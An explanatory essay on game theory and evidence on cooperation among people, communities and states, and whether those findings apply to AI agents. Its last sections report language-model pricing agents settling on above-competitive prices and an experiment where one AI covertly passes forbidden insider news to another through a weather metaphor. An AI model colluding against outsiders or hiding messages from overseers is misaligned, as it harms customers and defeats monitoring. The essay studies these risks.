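# Does the case for cooperation among people and states carry over to AI systems?

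## Cooperation, defection and staying apart

Cooperation means acting for a joint benefit while giving something up or taking a risk. Two farms that share a harvester cooperate. So do two firms that fix prices at their customers' expense, so cooperation can harm outsiders. The opposite, defection, means taking a private gain that leaves the other side worse off. Since about 1950, economists, biologists and political scientists have studied when self-interested parties will cooperate. They have found that people, institutions and countries often do better by cooperating than by exploiting each other or keeping apart, provided certain conditions hold. Companies now deploy AI agents, which are systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps, and these agents deal with people and with one another. Whether the finding applies to them too depends on what the conditions are and why they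 matter.

### One round

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker named it and added the story of two suspects whom the police separately tempt to testify against each other. In the model, two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the version below, A's payoff is listed first.

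| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection therefore dominates, meaning it gives A more whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1. If both had cooperated, each would have got 2. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not, because either player can gain 1 by switching to defection. Economists use the term "social dilemma" for any situation in which each party gains by defecting but all lose if all defect.

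Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and the two often cooperated. The mathematician John Nash remarked that rational play over many rounds can differ from rational play in one.

### Many rounds

Suppose that after each round the same two players meet again with probability δ, the continuation probability. Each adopts permanent retaliation: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for good. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1−δ), so a player who never cheats can expect 2/(1−δ) in all. A player who cheats now gets 3 at once and 1 in every later round, which comes to 3 + δ/(1−δ). Honesty is at least as good when

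2/(1−δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1−δ), that is, when δ ≥ (3−2)/(3−1) = 1/2.

The numerator is the gain from cheating once, and the denominator is the difference between the cheat's payoff in that round and the lower payoff in each round that follows. At δ = 1/2 the pair expects to play two rounds in total, so the threshold is low. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold. When δ is below 1/2, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round, but at exactly 1/2 there are many others. They interpret δ as patience, the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one. Impatience and the risk of never meeting again have the same effect on the calculation.

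The argument fails if both players know which round is last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both defect in it. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Yet in experiments people often do cooperate in long games with a fixed end. One explanation that Fudenberg and Maskin develop is that players are unsure what sort of partner they have. If there is a small chance that the partner will retaliate even at a loss, a player does better by treating the partner well, and the partner gains by keeping the player unsure.

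The folk theorem, which game theorists knew long before anyone published it, extends the result to a much wider range of outcomes. If δ is close enough to 1, some equilibrium produces any pair of average payoffs that is possible in the game and gives each player more than that player could guarantee alone. In the game above, each player can guarantee 1 by always defecting, so an average of 2 each qualifies. B could also always cooperate while A defects in two rounds out of five, giving A an average of 2.4 and B 1.2. B keeps cooperating because defecting would lead to mutual defection, which gives B only 1 a round. Permanent mutual defection also remains an equilibrium at every δ, since a player who cooperates alone against a defector loses 1 a round.

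So repetition makes cooperation possible without making it likely. The equilibrium a pair reaches depends on habit, expectations, or an outside arrangement such as a contract or a mediator. The theorem also assumes that each player can see what the other did. Fudenberg and Maskin note that it can fail, even with two players, when players see only results and those are affected by luck.

### A third choice

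The players may also be isolated, meaning that they don't interact, either by choice or because someone keeps them apart. Suppose isolation is worth 1.5 a round to each player, which is better than mutual defection but worse than mutual cooperation.

If a share p of partners cooperate, a party that always cooperates earns 2p on average, so it does better than the 1.5 it gets by staying apart only when p is above 75%. A party that always defects earns 3p + (1−p) = 1 + 2p, so it gains from engaging once p is above 25%. Between those two figures, defectors have a reason to engage and unconditional cooperators have a reason to stay apart, which can only lower p.

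The outside option, what a party gets if it does not deal with the other, also changes the repeated game. Suppose the only penalty for cheating is that the partner leaves, after which both get 1.5 for every round the relationship would have lasted. The condition for cooperation becomes 2/(1−δ) ≥ 3 + 1.5δ/(1−δ), or δ ≥ (3−2)/(3−1.5) = 2/3, so the pair now needs three expected rounds instead of two. If isolation is worth 1.75, the threshold rises to 0.8. A good outside option can therefore make cooperation harder to sustain, because the cheat has less to lose. But it also protects B, who would leave the lopsided arrangement above because 1.2 is less than 1.5.

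*Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2024) models players who can quit after any round and draw a new partner who knows nothing of their past. A population that cooperates from the first meeting is then no longer in equilibrium, because a player can defect, leave and do the same to the next partner, earning 3 every round. The remedy is to begin each partnership with a probation period of mutual defection. In the game above, one round of probation is too short. A defector who sits through it earns 1, then 3, then leaves, for an average of about 2 per round. Honest players average less than that because they too go through probation whenever a partnership ends. With two rounds of probation, the defector's average drops to about 1.67, and honest players average more than that if partnerships last long enough.

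Nonetheless, when Graser and colleagues simulated evolution with and without the option to leave, average cooperation was 42% higher with it, though they note that the exact figure depends on the range of payoffs they chose. No combination of payoffs and δ produced less cooperation with the option than without it. This is partly because cooperators leave defectors and stay with each other, an effect that the two-player calculation above cannot include.

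Experiments with people do not settle which force is stronger. Wilson and Wu, in *At-Will Relationships*, varied the value of walking away from a repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that this changed whether people punished by defecting or by leaving, but broadly did not affect cooperation rates. In *Better stuck together or free to go?*, an experiment on joint projects, high barriers to exit raised welfare. Once leaving was possible, many subjects left, often because they feared exploitation or expected their partner to leave first. Freedom to leave may have done more harm there because chance affected the projects' results and partners could monitor each other only imperfectly, so a bad outcome did not prove bad faith.

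### Axelrod's tournaments

None of this settles how to play against strangers who use different strategies. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts on the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs for a tournament. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) presented the results as a primer on how to play well. Fourteen programs, plus one that chose at random, each played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. In each round, both players scored 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, it scored 5 and the other scored 0. The program with the most total points was the simplest entry, Anatol Rapoport's tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's previous move.

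Axelrod circulated the analysis and ran a second tournament with 63 programs, this time without telling entrants how long the matches would be. Tit for tat won again. Axelrod thought it won because it was "nice" (never the first to defect), quick to retaliate, quick to forgive and easy to understand.

Tit for tat can never outscore the partner it is playing. It wins by scoring well with many partners while more aggressive programs lower each other's scores. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015; this is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol) examines how far that success depended on the set-up. The eight nice programs in the first tournament scored about the same against each other, so their ranking depended largely on two other entries, which Axelrod called kingmakers. Tit for tat scored 597 points against each kingmaker, close to the 600 that unbroken cooperation yields. The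 runner-up scored 601 against one and only 310 against the other.

Rapoport and colleagues then re-scored the tournament as a two-stage contest, with three groups of five and a final among the group winners, over all 756,756 possible draws. Tit for tat won 11% of the draws, and the original tournament's runner-up won 30%. Together, though, the nice programs won 99.7%. The re-scoring therefore weakens the case for tit for tat much more than it weakens the general advice not to defect first.

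Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) did a similar audit of the second tournament in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. They got the surviving Fortran code to run and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the replays. An entry by Otto Borufsen, roughly tit for tat with a mechanism for ending feuds, won 31%, so with different luck it might have become the famous one. The field was also friendly, with programs cooperating 75% of the time on average. Entrants had read about the first tournament, and many had designed their programs to get along with tit for tat.

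Noise does more damage. If two tit for tat players meet in the 2, 2 / 0, 3 game and one defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns scoring 3 and 0. Each then averages 1.5, the same as in isolation. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random, cooperation across the field fell from 75% to 65%. Tit for tat lost its lead and finished below Borufsen's program, which came tenth.

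Theorists have proposed two repairs. Generous tit for tat sometimes leaves a defection unpunished, which ends the feud. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good payoff (2 or 3) and changes it after a bad one (0 or 1). After one slip, two such players both defect once and then both return to cooperating. But a player who defects deliberately gets the same response, earning 3 and then 1, the same 4 points as two rounds of mutual cooperation. The rule therefore deters cheating only if mutual cooperation earns more than it does here.

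Changing the entrants also affects the results. In the replay by Knight and colleagues, which had 272 programs, strategies produced by computer optimisation took most of the top places, and the best of Axelrod's original entries came sixteenth. The leading strategies cooperated with one another and appear to have exploited weak ones. Their play fits the advice "be a little envious" better than Axelrod's advice not to be envious.

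### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a simple strategy can force an unfair split on an opponent in this game. Most people in the field had assumed for thirty years that this was impossible. Each strategy consists of four numbers, the chances of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. For certain choices of these numbers, the two players' long-run average scores must lie on a fixed straight line whatever the opponent does. An extortioner picks a line on which its own gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple of the opponent's gain.

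With Axelrod's payoffs and a multiple of 3, one such player cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only the opponent defected, 7/26 after only the player itself defected, and 0 after mutual defection. The opponent does best by always cooperating. The extortioner then averages about 3.73 points per round and the opponent about 1.91, which is 2.73 and 0.91 more than the 1 point each would get from mutual defection.

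Who gives in depends on how the victim thinks. In every numerical run that Press and Dyson tried, a victim that adjusted its play step by step to raise its own score ended up cooperating fully. A victim that believes the extortioner might change course can refuse to give in, which lowers both players' scores, and hold out for better terms, but refusing achieves nothing if the extortioner's strategy is fixed.

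Extortioners do badly among themselves, though. When two of them meet, each must gain three times what the other gains. Only zero satisfies both, so they are stuck with mutual defection, and a population of them scores poorly. Extortioners could avoid this by recognising each other and not extorting their own kind, but Adami and Hintze, in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012), argue that this advantage would not last, since opponents would evolve to defeat the recognition. In the tournament replays, when Knight and colleagues added strategies of the Press and Dyson type to Axelrod's field, a generous one came first and the rest were scattered through the ranking.

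Extortion can work against people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports a laboratory experiment in which people played against either an extortionate or a generous program. The extortionate program earned more than the generous one when the game was long and the subjects knew they faced a computer. Perhaps they saw no point in punishing a program.

### Five routes to cooperation

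The biologist Martin Nowak has grouped the ways natural selection can favour cooperation into five rules. In each, a cooperator gives up an amount c so that someone else gains an amount b. In the running example, c = 1 and b = 2, because cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, whatever the partner does.

| Route | Condition | With b = 2, c = 1 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
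| Kin selection | r > c/b, where r is relatedness, the chance of sharing a gene | r above 1/2; full siblings, at exactly 1/2, just miss | A woman feeds her hungry brother |
| Direct reciprocity | w > c/b, where w is the chance of meeting again (δ above) | w above 1/2 | Two neighbours take turns minding each other's children |
| Indirect reciprocity | q > c/b, where q is the chance of knowing someone's reputation | q above 1/2 | Buyers trust a stranger whom earlier buyers praised |
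| Network reciprocity | b/c > k, where k is the average number of neighbours | Fewer than two neighbours | Farmers help the farms next to theirs and prosper in clusters |
| Group selection | b/c > 1 + n/m, where n is the maximum group size and m the number of groups | n smaller than m | Villages that share food grow, split and displace those that do not |

Direct reciprocity means treating a partner as that partner treated you earlier, and Nowak's rule for it gives the same threshold, 1/2, as the calculation for permanent retaliation. Indirect reciprocity, or reputation, means treating a partner as that partner treated others. The thresholds in the third column are high because the benefit is only twice the cost. If it were ten times the cost, the threshold for direct reciprocity would be a one-in-ten chance of meeting again, and each member of a network could have up to nine neighbours.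 The group rule is an approximation for weak selection and groups that seldom split.

The rules don't require goodwill, and the biological versions don't require reasoning either, so they don't exclude machines. It is less clear which of the conditions a machine meets. An instance, one running copy of a model, may stop when its task is done, and then δ depends on whether anything carries its memory into the next encounter. Reputation requires a name that stays with the same party, and software is easy to copy and rename. Two instances of the same model are alike in a way no siblings are, though it is unclear whether that likeness can take the place of r. Retaliation deters only a party that cares about later rounds. The choice to walk away with a payoff of 1.5 may belong to whoever deployed the agent.

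## What the evidence on people, institutions and states supports

In the model above, two players who expect to meet only twice can sustain cooperation, but people need a much higher chance of meeting again. Economists have tested the model by having volunteers play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with a known chance δ that each round leads to another. When a game ends, each volunteer starts a new one, usually with a different partner. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools the raw data from 15 papers on such experiments. The data cover 2,415 subjects, 157,170 choices and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, including some single-round games for comparison.

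Beginners pay little attention to δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate its effect for payoffs slightly milder than those in the 2, 2 / 0, 3 game, with 2.5 instead of 3 for cheating a cooperator and 0.5 instead of 0 for the victim. In a subject's first game, raising δ from about 0.1 to about 0.9 lifts cooperation in the opening round from 49% to 62%. By the fifteenth game, the same change lifts it from 20% to 81%. People therefore learn to cooperate when δ is high and to defect when it is low. This probably explains why the earliest experiments, in which each subject played a single game under each set of conditions, found only a weak effect of repetition.

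### Doubt about the partner

By the fifteenth game, 53% of subjects cooperated in the first round when mutual cooperation was a theoretically possible equilibrium, compared with 17% when it was not. The difference is in the direction theory predicts, but nearly half the subjects still defected in the first round of games where cooperation could have lasted.

The likeliest reason is that nobody can be sure what the partner will do. Suppose a player thinks the partner will either retaliate permanently after a defection or always defect. In the 2, 2 / 0, 3 game with δ = 0.75, the pair can expect four rounds. A player who uses permanent retaliation earns 8 against another retaliator and 3 against a defector. A player who always defects earns 6 and 4. If p is the chance that the partner is a retaliator, cooperating pays when

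8p + 3(1−p) ≥ 6p + 4(1−p), that is, when p ≥ 1/3.

At δ = 1/2, the threshold from the previous section, the same calculation gives p = 1, so cooperating makes sense only for someone who is certain of the partner.

The required p depends heavily on the payoff to a player who cooperates alone, which does not affect the equilibrium threshold. The pooled data include four sets of payoffs, all with δ = 0.75, that differ only in this payoff once rescaled to match the running example. The table gives the results for the opening round of the seventh game.

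| Payoff to a lone cooperator | Smallest p at which cooperating pays | Subjects who cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 11% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 54% |
| 0 | 33% | 40% |
| −7 | 80% | 0% |

The rows come from different laboratories, and the last rests on only 20 people, but the pattern fits the rest of the data. With a lone cooperator's payoff at 0 and δ raised to 0.9, the required p drops to 11% and cooperation rises from 40% to 70%. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that people cooperate about as rarely as in a single round when cooperation is possible in equilibrium but would not earn more than defecting against a partner who is equally likely to be a retaliator or a defector. Cooperation rates are high only where cooperating earns more even for a player who seriously doubts that the partner will cooperate.

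Experience changes those doubts. A subject whose last partner opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next partner, who was usually a different person. A last game that happened to run for 15 rounds instead of 5 added another 6 points. Two groups playing under the same rules could therefore end up cooperating at different rates, because a few lucky or unlucky early games change what people expect.

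Most of the cooperation was conditional, and few people cooperated regardless of what their partner did. In 15 of the 17 treatments where researchers had estimated people's strategies or asked about them directly, the majority were always defecting, permanent retaliation or tit for tat. Win-stay, lose-shift, which does well in simulations, never made up a sizeable share.

The evidence is mixed on whether people cooperate less when they know which round is the last. Some experiments found that they do, in games with the same expected length. One experiment on group projects found no difference in average contributions, though contributions fell more sharply at the end when people knew which round was the last.

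### Punishing the wrong people

In a pair, a player can defect to punish a partner who cheats. In a larger group, defecting also hurts members who have done nothing wrong, so the group needs a way to single out the offender. Wolitzky (2022) surveys the theory in *Cooperation in Large Societies* and emphasises that how much cooperation is possible depends on who meets whom, what they know, and which rewards and punishments are feasible.

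Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, tested one kind of punishment on 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. They put the students in anonymous groups of four. In each round every member received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project, and each token in the project paid 0.4 to every member. A contributor lost 0.6 on each token, while the group gained 0.6. Each member ended the round with 32 tokens if all four contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed. Someone who kept everything while the other three gave everything ended with 44.

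Groups played ten rounds like this and ten in which members could also punish one another after seeing what everyone had contributed. A member could pay one token to reduce someone else's earnings by three. Each punishment therefore destroyed four tokens, and it had to bring in almost seven tokens of extra contributions to leave the group better off.

Without punishment, average contributions ranged from 4.9 tokens in Melbourne to 11.5 in Copenhagen, and they declined over time almost everywhere. With punishment, contributions held steady or rose over time, but the averages differed much more between cities. Adding punishment raised the average from 9.3 to 18 in Boston and from 4.9 to 14.1 in Melbourne, while the average stayed at about 10 in Muscat and fell from 6.4 to 5.7 in Athens. Contributions were higher with punishment in 11 of the 16 cities, though in some of these the increase was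 only weakly significant. The other five cities showed no significant difference.

The difference lay mainly in whom people punished. Students in every city punished members who gave less than they did, to a broadly similar extent. But in some cities they also punished members who gave as much or more, nearly as harshly, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its students contributed, with a rank correlation of −0.90 across the 16 cities. Revenge is one likely motive. Students did not know who had punished them, but high contributors were the obvious suspects, and people who had just lost tokens to punishment were more likely to punish high contributors in the next round.

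Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law is weak and where survey respondents more readily excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. This correlation across 16 groups of students can't show that weak rule of law causes antisocial punishment, and the students may not represent the people of their cities. Still, it is evidence against the idea that informal punishment can simply replace law. Herrmann and colleagues think the two work best together. They also note that their result contradicts earlier experiments in the United States and Western Europe, where punishment had always helped.

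### Forests, fisheries and canals

People who share a forest or a fishery can write their own rules, unlike subjects in a laboratory experiment, and they can do more than choose between two buttons. In *Beyond the Matrix*, Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024) point out that real cooperation often consists of many small acts, none of which counts as cooperating by itself, and that people coordinate by watching each other in a shared place. They also note that the rules in fisheries that last mostly concern where, when and how to fish, and seldom how much. That may be because a boat in the wrong bay is easier to spot than a catch that is slightly too large.

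Until the 1980s many scholars assumed that the users of a shared resource could not organise themselves and would ruin it unless the state or a private owner took over. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which users had managed such resources for a long time without either. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she proposed eight design principles that the lasting arrangements seemed to share.

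Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the principles against later research. They read 91 studies, which described 77 cases in enough detail to code. For each case, they recorded which principles were present and whether management had clearly succeeded or failed over the long run. They split three of the principles in two, which gives eleven rows.

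| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries of the resource itself | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to what each user puts in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Someone monitors use | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
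| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties that start small and rise | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| The state lets users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Small bodies nested within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Success was more common where each principle was present than where it was absent. Who the monitors answer to seems to matter even more than whether there are any. In one Nepalese forest, for example, households paid and supervised two guards themselves. In another, the local authorities paid the guards, the users had no part in supervising them, and overcutting was becoming a problem by the end of the study.

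The counts probably overstate the principles' effect. Cox and colleagues left a cell blank when a study did not mention a principle, and researchers are more likely to mention monitoring when they think it explains the outcome. The condition of a resource may also affect which rules people adopt. One analysis of 95 Indian forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hire guards once a forest is already in trouble. Some critics argue that the principles result from something more basic, such as trust, or a community whose members are all vulnerable to one another. If so, copying the rules into a place without those conditions may achieve little.

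The first row of the table also includes people who lose out, because villages that keep fish stocks healthy often do it mainly by shutting outsiders out of the fishing grounds.

### States without a world government

Communities that manage a commons can often turn to a court as a last resort, but states mostly cannot, because no higher authority can enforce their promises. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that states can cooperate anyway by building institutions that make agreements easier to reach and check. In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), Axelrod and Keohane expected cooperation to be easier when states share interests, expect to deal with each other for a long time, and are few in number. The number of states matters because reciprocity works only if they can identify a defector, retaliate against it alone, and have enough incentive to do so. Downs and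 Jones describe reputation as the linchpin of the theory that grew out of this work.

States comply with most of their treaties, which seems to confirm the theory. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is high and has needed little enforcement. But they argue that this is weak evidence of cooperation, because states choose which treaties to write and sign, and often choose ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. A treaty that capped each member's emissions just above their current level would have perfect compliance but no effect. Agreements that require substantial sacrifice also make cheating more tempting, so the success of easy treaties without enforcement doesn't show that harder ones would succeed without it.

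Measuring what treaties change avoids this objection. Over ten years, Steven Hoffman and a team of researchers went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies that tried to do this, as Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The team published its results in 2022, and Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises them for policymakers. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall, and some may have done harm. Studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with increases in child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with one of the largest reductions.

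Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This fits the argument of Downs and colleagues, as well as the laboratory results, in which cooperation depends on a credible response to defection. It also suggests why trade might be different. If one country raises a tariff, its partner notices, suffers and can raise one in return. But if a government mistreats its own citizens, other governments lose little and can't sensibly retaliate by mistreating their own.

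But "no measurable effect" can mean either that a treaty failed or that few people have studied it well. An average near zero can also hide exceptions such as the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out and is widely regarded as a success. Treaties also don't get enforcement clauses at random. States may accept penalties mainly in agreements they already expect to keep.

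The timing is also puzzling. The effects were largest when countries signed the treaty, much smaller when they ratified it, and absent when it took legal force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing change what governments regard as normal behaviour. But the same pattern would appear if governments tended to sign just as they were changing course for other reasons.

### When a long future gets in the way

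A higher δ has helped in every case so far, but James Fearon pointed out in 1998 that it can also do harm, because states have to agree on terms before they can enforce them. The longer an agreement will last, the more its exact terms matter, so each side has more reason to hold out for better ones.

The running example can show the size of this effect. Suppose two deals are available. One gives A an average of 2.4 a round and B 1.2, and the other reverses the shares. Until they agree, both defect and get 1. A has offered the first deal. If B refuses for one round, B gives up 0.2 now for some chance q that A will concede, which would bring B an extra 1.2 in every later round. If A does not concede, B accepts the original offer. Refusing pays when

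q × 1.2 × δ/(1−δ) > 0.2, that is, when q > (1−δ)/(6δ).

At δ = 0.9, B should hold out if there is about a 2% chance that A will give way. At δ = 0.99, a 0.2% chance is enough. A can reason the same way, so two patient parties may go a long time without cooperating, even when they have every reason to.

Poirier and Hoffman report suggestive evidence that treaties from larger forums had weaker effects, perhaps because negotiators who need everyone's consent water down the text. If they don't, they may not reach an agreement at all. In August 2025, talks on a UN plastics treaty collapsed for the second time, after 12 days without any progress on the text, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*.

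### What isolation costs a country

The evidence so far compares cooperation with defection. To find out what countries lose through isolation, economists need a country that switched between isolation and trade so quickly that little else changed, and two cases come close.

Japan shut out almost all foreign trade for more than two centuries, until treaties signed under pressure from American warships opened its ports in 1859. In *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (2005), Daniel Bernhofen and John Brown used prices from before the opening and records of Japan's trade afterwards to estimate how much more income Japan would have needed in 1851–53 to afford what it could have consumed with trade. They put the figure at no more than 8 or 9% of GDP. This is an upper limit because people could have been just as well off with a cheaper mix of goods that suited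 the old prices. The estimate covers only the gain from specialising and exchanging. It leaves out the effects of foreign machinery, ideas and competition, which build up over decades and may well be larger.

By contrast, the United States restricted its own trade. In December 1807, President Thomas Jefferson banned American ships from foreign trade because Britain and France, at war with each other, were seizing them. The embargo lasted until March 1809. Douglas Irwin, in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (2005), used monthly prices to estimate that it cost about 5% of the country's 1807 output. Exports and shipping earned about 13% at the time. The loss was smaller than that because some trade continued and American producers began making goods that the country used to import. A permanent embargo could have cost more or less, because 15 months gave producers little time to adapt but also gave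 the economy little time to fall behind in technology.

Both estimates are for whole countries and don't show who within them gained or lost. They suggest that isolation costs a good deal but that a country can survive it. Whether isolation is worthwhile also depends on the alternatives. Jefferson was choosing between an embargo, continued seizures and war, and many wars cost more than 5% of output. Japan opened its ports under threat, on terms that favoured the foreigners, so its gains from trade don't show that it benefited from every part of the opening.

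Contact can also weaken existing cooperation. Several of the studies that Cox and colleagues reviewed found that shared forests and fisheries deteriorated once a community gained access to outside markets. Among 48 irrigation communities in south India, those with closer ties to towns and markets generally cooperated less. One reason is that villagers who can find work elsewhere depend less on the canal.

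### Cooperating in order to fight

Herrmann and colleagues list everyday situations with the same structure as their experiment, starting with warfare. Soldiers who fight instead of running away make a personal sacrifice to benefit their side, as students do when they put tokens into the common project.

A small change to that experiment shows how cooperation within groups can leave everyone worse off. Suppose there are two groups of four, and each token a member contributes pays 0.4 to everyone in their own group and takes 0.4 from everyone in the other. If everyone contributes fully, each person gains 32 from their own group, loses 32 to the other, and ends with nothing. If nobody contributed, each would keep 20. The more both groups contribute, the worse everyone does. Yet if only one group contributes, its members end with 32 each and the others with −12, so neither group wants to be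 the one that fails to organise.

Human cooperation may have evolved alongside hostility to outsiders. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), Choi and Bowles simulated early human groups and found that neither self-sacrifice for one's own group nor hostility to outsiders could have spread alone, though the two could have evolved together. A simulation can show only that this was possible, but that is still a reason not to treat a group's ability to cooperate as evidence that it will treat other groups well.

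### The conditions

The evidence suggests that people, institutions and states tend to do better by cooperating than by exploiting each other when they expect to keep dealing with each other, when being let down would not ruin them, when they can see who did what, and when cheats are punished and cooperators are not. It also helps if people subject to the rules have a say in them and benefit in proportion to what they contribute. But the parties must first agree on terms, and expecting to deal with each other for a long time can make agreement harder.

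The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others. Experimenters have directly varied how long an interaction is likely to continue and how much people lose when a partner fails to cooperate, and both have large effects. For monitoring, fair shares and a say in the rules, most of the evidence comes from comparing communities that also differ in many other ways. The claim that cooperation beats isolation is narrower, because it depends on how much the parties have to exchange and what else contact brings. Nearly all of this evidence covers only the gains to those who take part.

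## The view that the case for cooperation carries over to machines

One view is that the case for cooperation carries over to machines, since none of these conditions requires a human mind. People who hold this view disagree about how much cooperation will develop without intervention. Some expect competition to eliminate uncooperative AI systems. Others want the law to let AI systems trade on their own account, or want developers to design systems with the expectation that everyone else will respond to them.

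### Leaving it to competition

The most relaxed view is that nobody needs to design AI systems to cooperate. Users will drop a system that cheats, regulators will ban it and better-behaved rivals will take its customers, so the systems that survive will be cooperative. Research on human cooperation gives this some support. Tit for tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments without ever defecting first, and the option to leave a bad partner raised cooperation in simulations by Graser and colleagues. A developer that sells one model to millions of customers also has a lot to lose if it gets a reputation for cheating.

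Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) accept in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that selection can produce cooperation, but only under conditions that AI deployment tends not to meet. Partners have to meet repeatedly and recognise each other, and cheats have to be punished or lose their reputation before too much damage builds up. Yet many AI systems deal with strangers or through intermediaries, and a company can retrain a system or deploy it through a shell company, which makes it hard to connect the system with its past conduct.

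How quickly models are replaced also matters. If a developer replaces its model every three months and buyers need six months to find out that a model cheats, the model is off the market before it gets a bad reputation. Buyers can still judge the developer by its record, so competition probably disciplines developers better than it disciplines individual models.

Users may also select for the wrong thing, since they have good reason to drop an agent that cheats them but less reason to drop one that cheats other people on their behalf. In experiments, pricing agents built on language models have settled on prices above the competitive level, and a seller would have little reason to drop an agent for that. Trivedi and colleagues do cite one experiment, by Tonini and Galke, in which competition between groups led language-model agents to cooperate. But the agents played a repeated prisoner's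 dilemma with identifiable partners and fixed rules, so the experiment built in the conditions that are in doubt.

Trivedi and colleagues doubt that rules alone will be enough to protect the outsiders, because a capable system can look for gaps in the rules faster than regulators can close them. They compare AI with cars, where lawsuits after accidents did not prevent enough harm and manufacturers eventually had to build in seatbelts, crumple zones and airbags.

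### Many intelligences under common rules

Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann put more weight on the rules of competition. *Welcome New Players*, a chapter on AI in their book *Gaming the Future*, comes from the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit that promotes new technology. In the chapter, they argue that civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence, because it combines the abilities of people and institutions to solve problems that none could solve alone. It increasingly does this through voluntary dealings, which each party enters only if it expects to be better off by its own standards.

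They would admit AI systems to this arrangement instead of trying to build one supreme system with the right values. Nobody would then have to settle which values are right, which philosophers have never agreed on. They argue that an AI system that wants more resources is no threat as long as it can get them only by offering something others want.

That "only" depends on the parties being able to hold each other in check, so no party can be nearly as large as all the others combined. The model is the United States Constitution, which limited each official's powers and set institutions against one another. The framers accepted slower government because they worried more about tyranny than inefficiency. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann see the same principle in secure operating systems, where each program has only the permissions it needs and must request the rest from other programs.

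They also think pursuing a single dominant system is dangerous even if nobody succeeds. A government that believes, even wrongly, that a rival is about to gain permanent control of the world through AI has a reason to attack first.

AI systems might even cooperate in ways that people cannot. Suppose Alice and Bob agree to exchange their work. Each tells an agent to release it when the other's contribution arrives, and each can read the code of the other's agent. Neither has to trust a promise, because both can see what the agents will do. The Foresight Institute chapter cites research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggesting that agents able to read each other's code might cooperate where people would be expected to defect. The chapter also raises the concern that AI systems could use this ability to cooperate with each other better than humans can.

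They also worry about deception. People are fairly bad at hiding their motives, which makes it easier for them to trust each other. In an experiment by de Witt and colleagues, an AI system had inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to reveal, but it was allowed to discuss the weather. When asked about the company's shares, it mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second AI system worked out the bad news from that.

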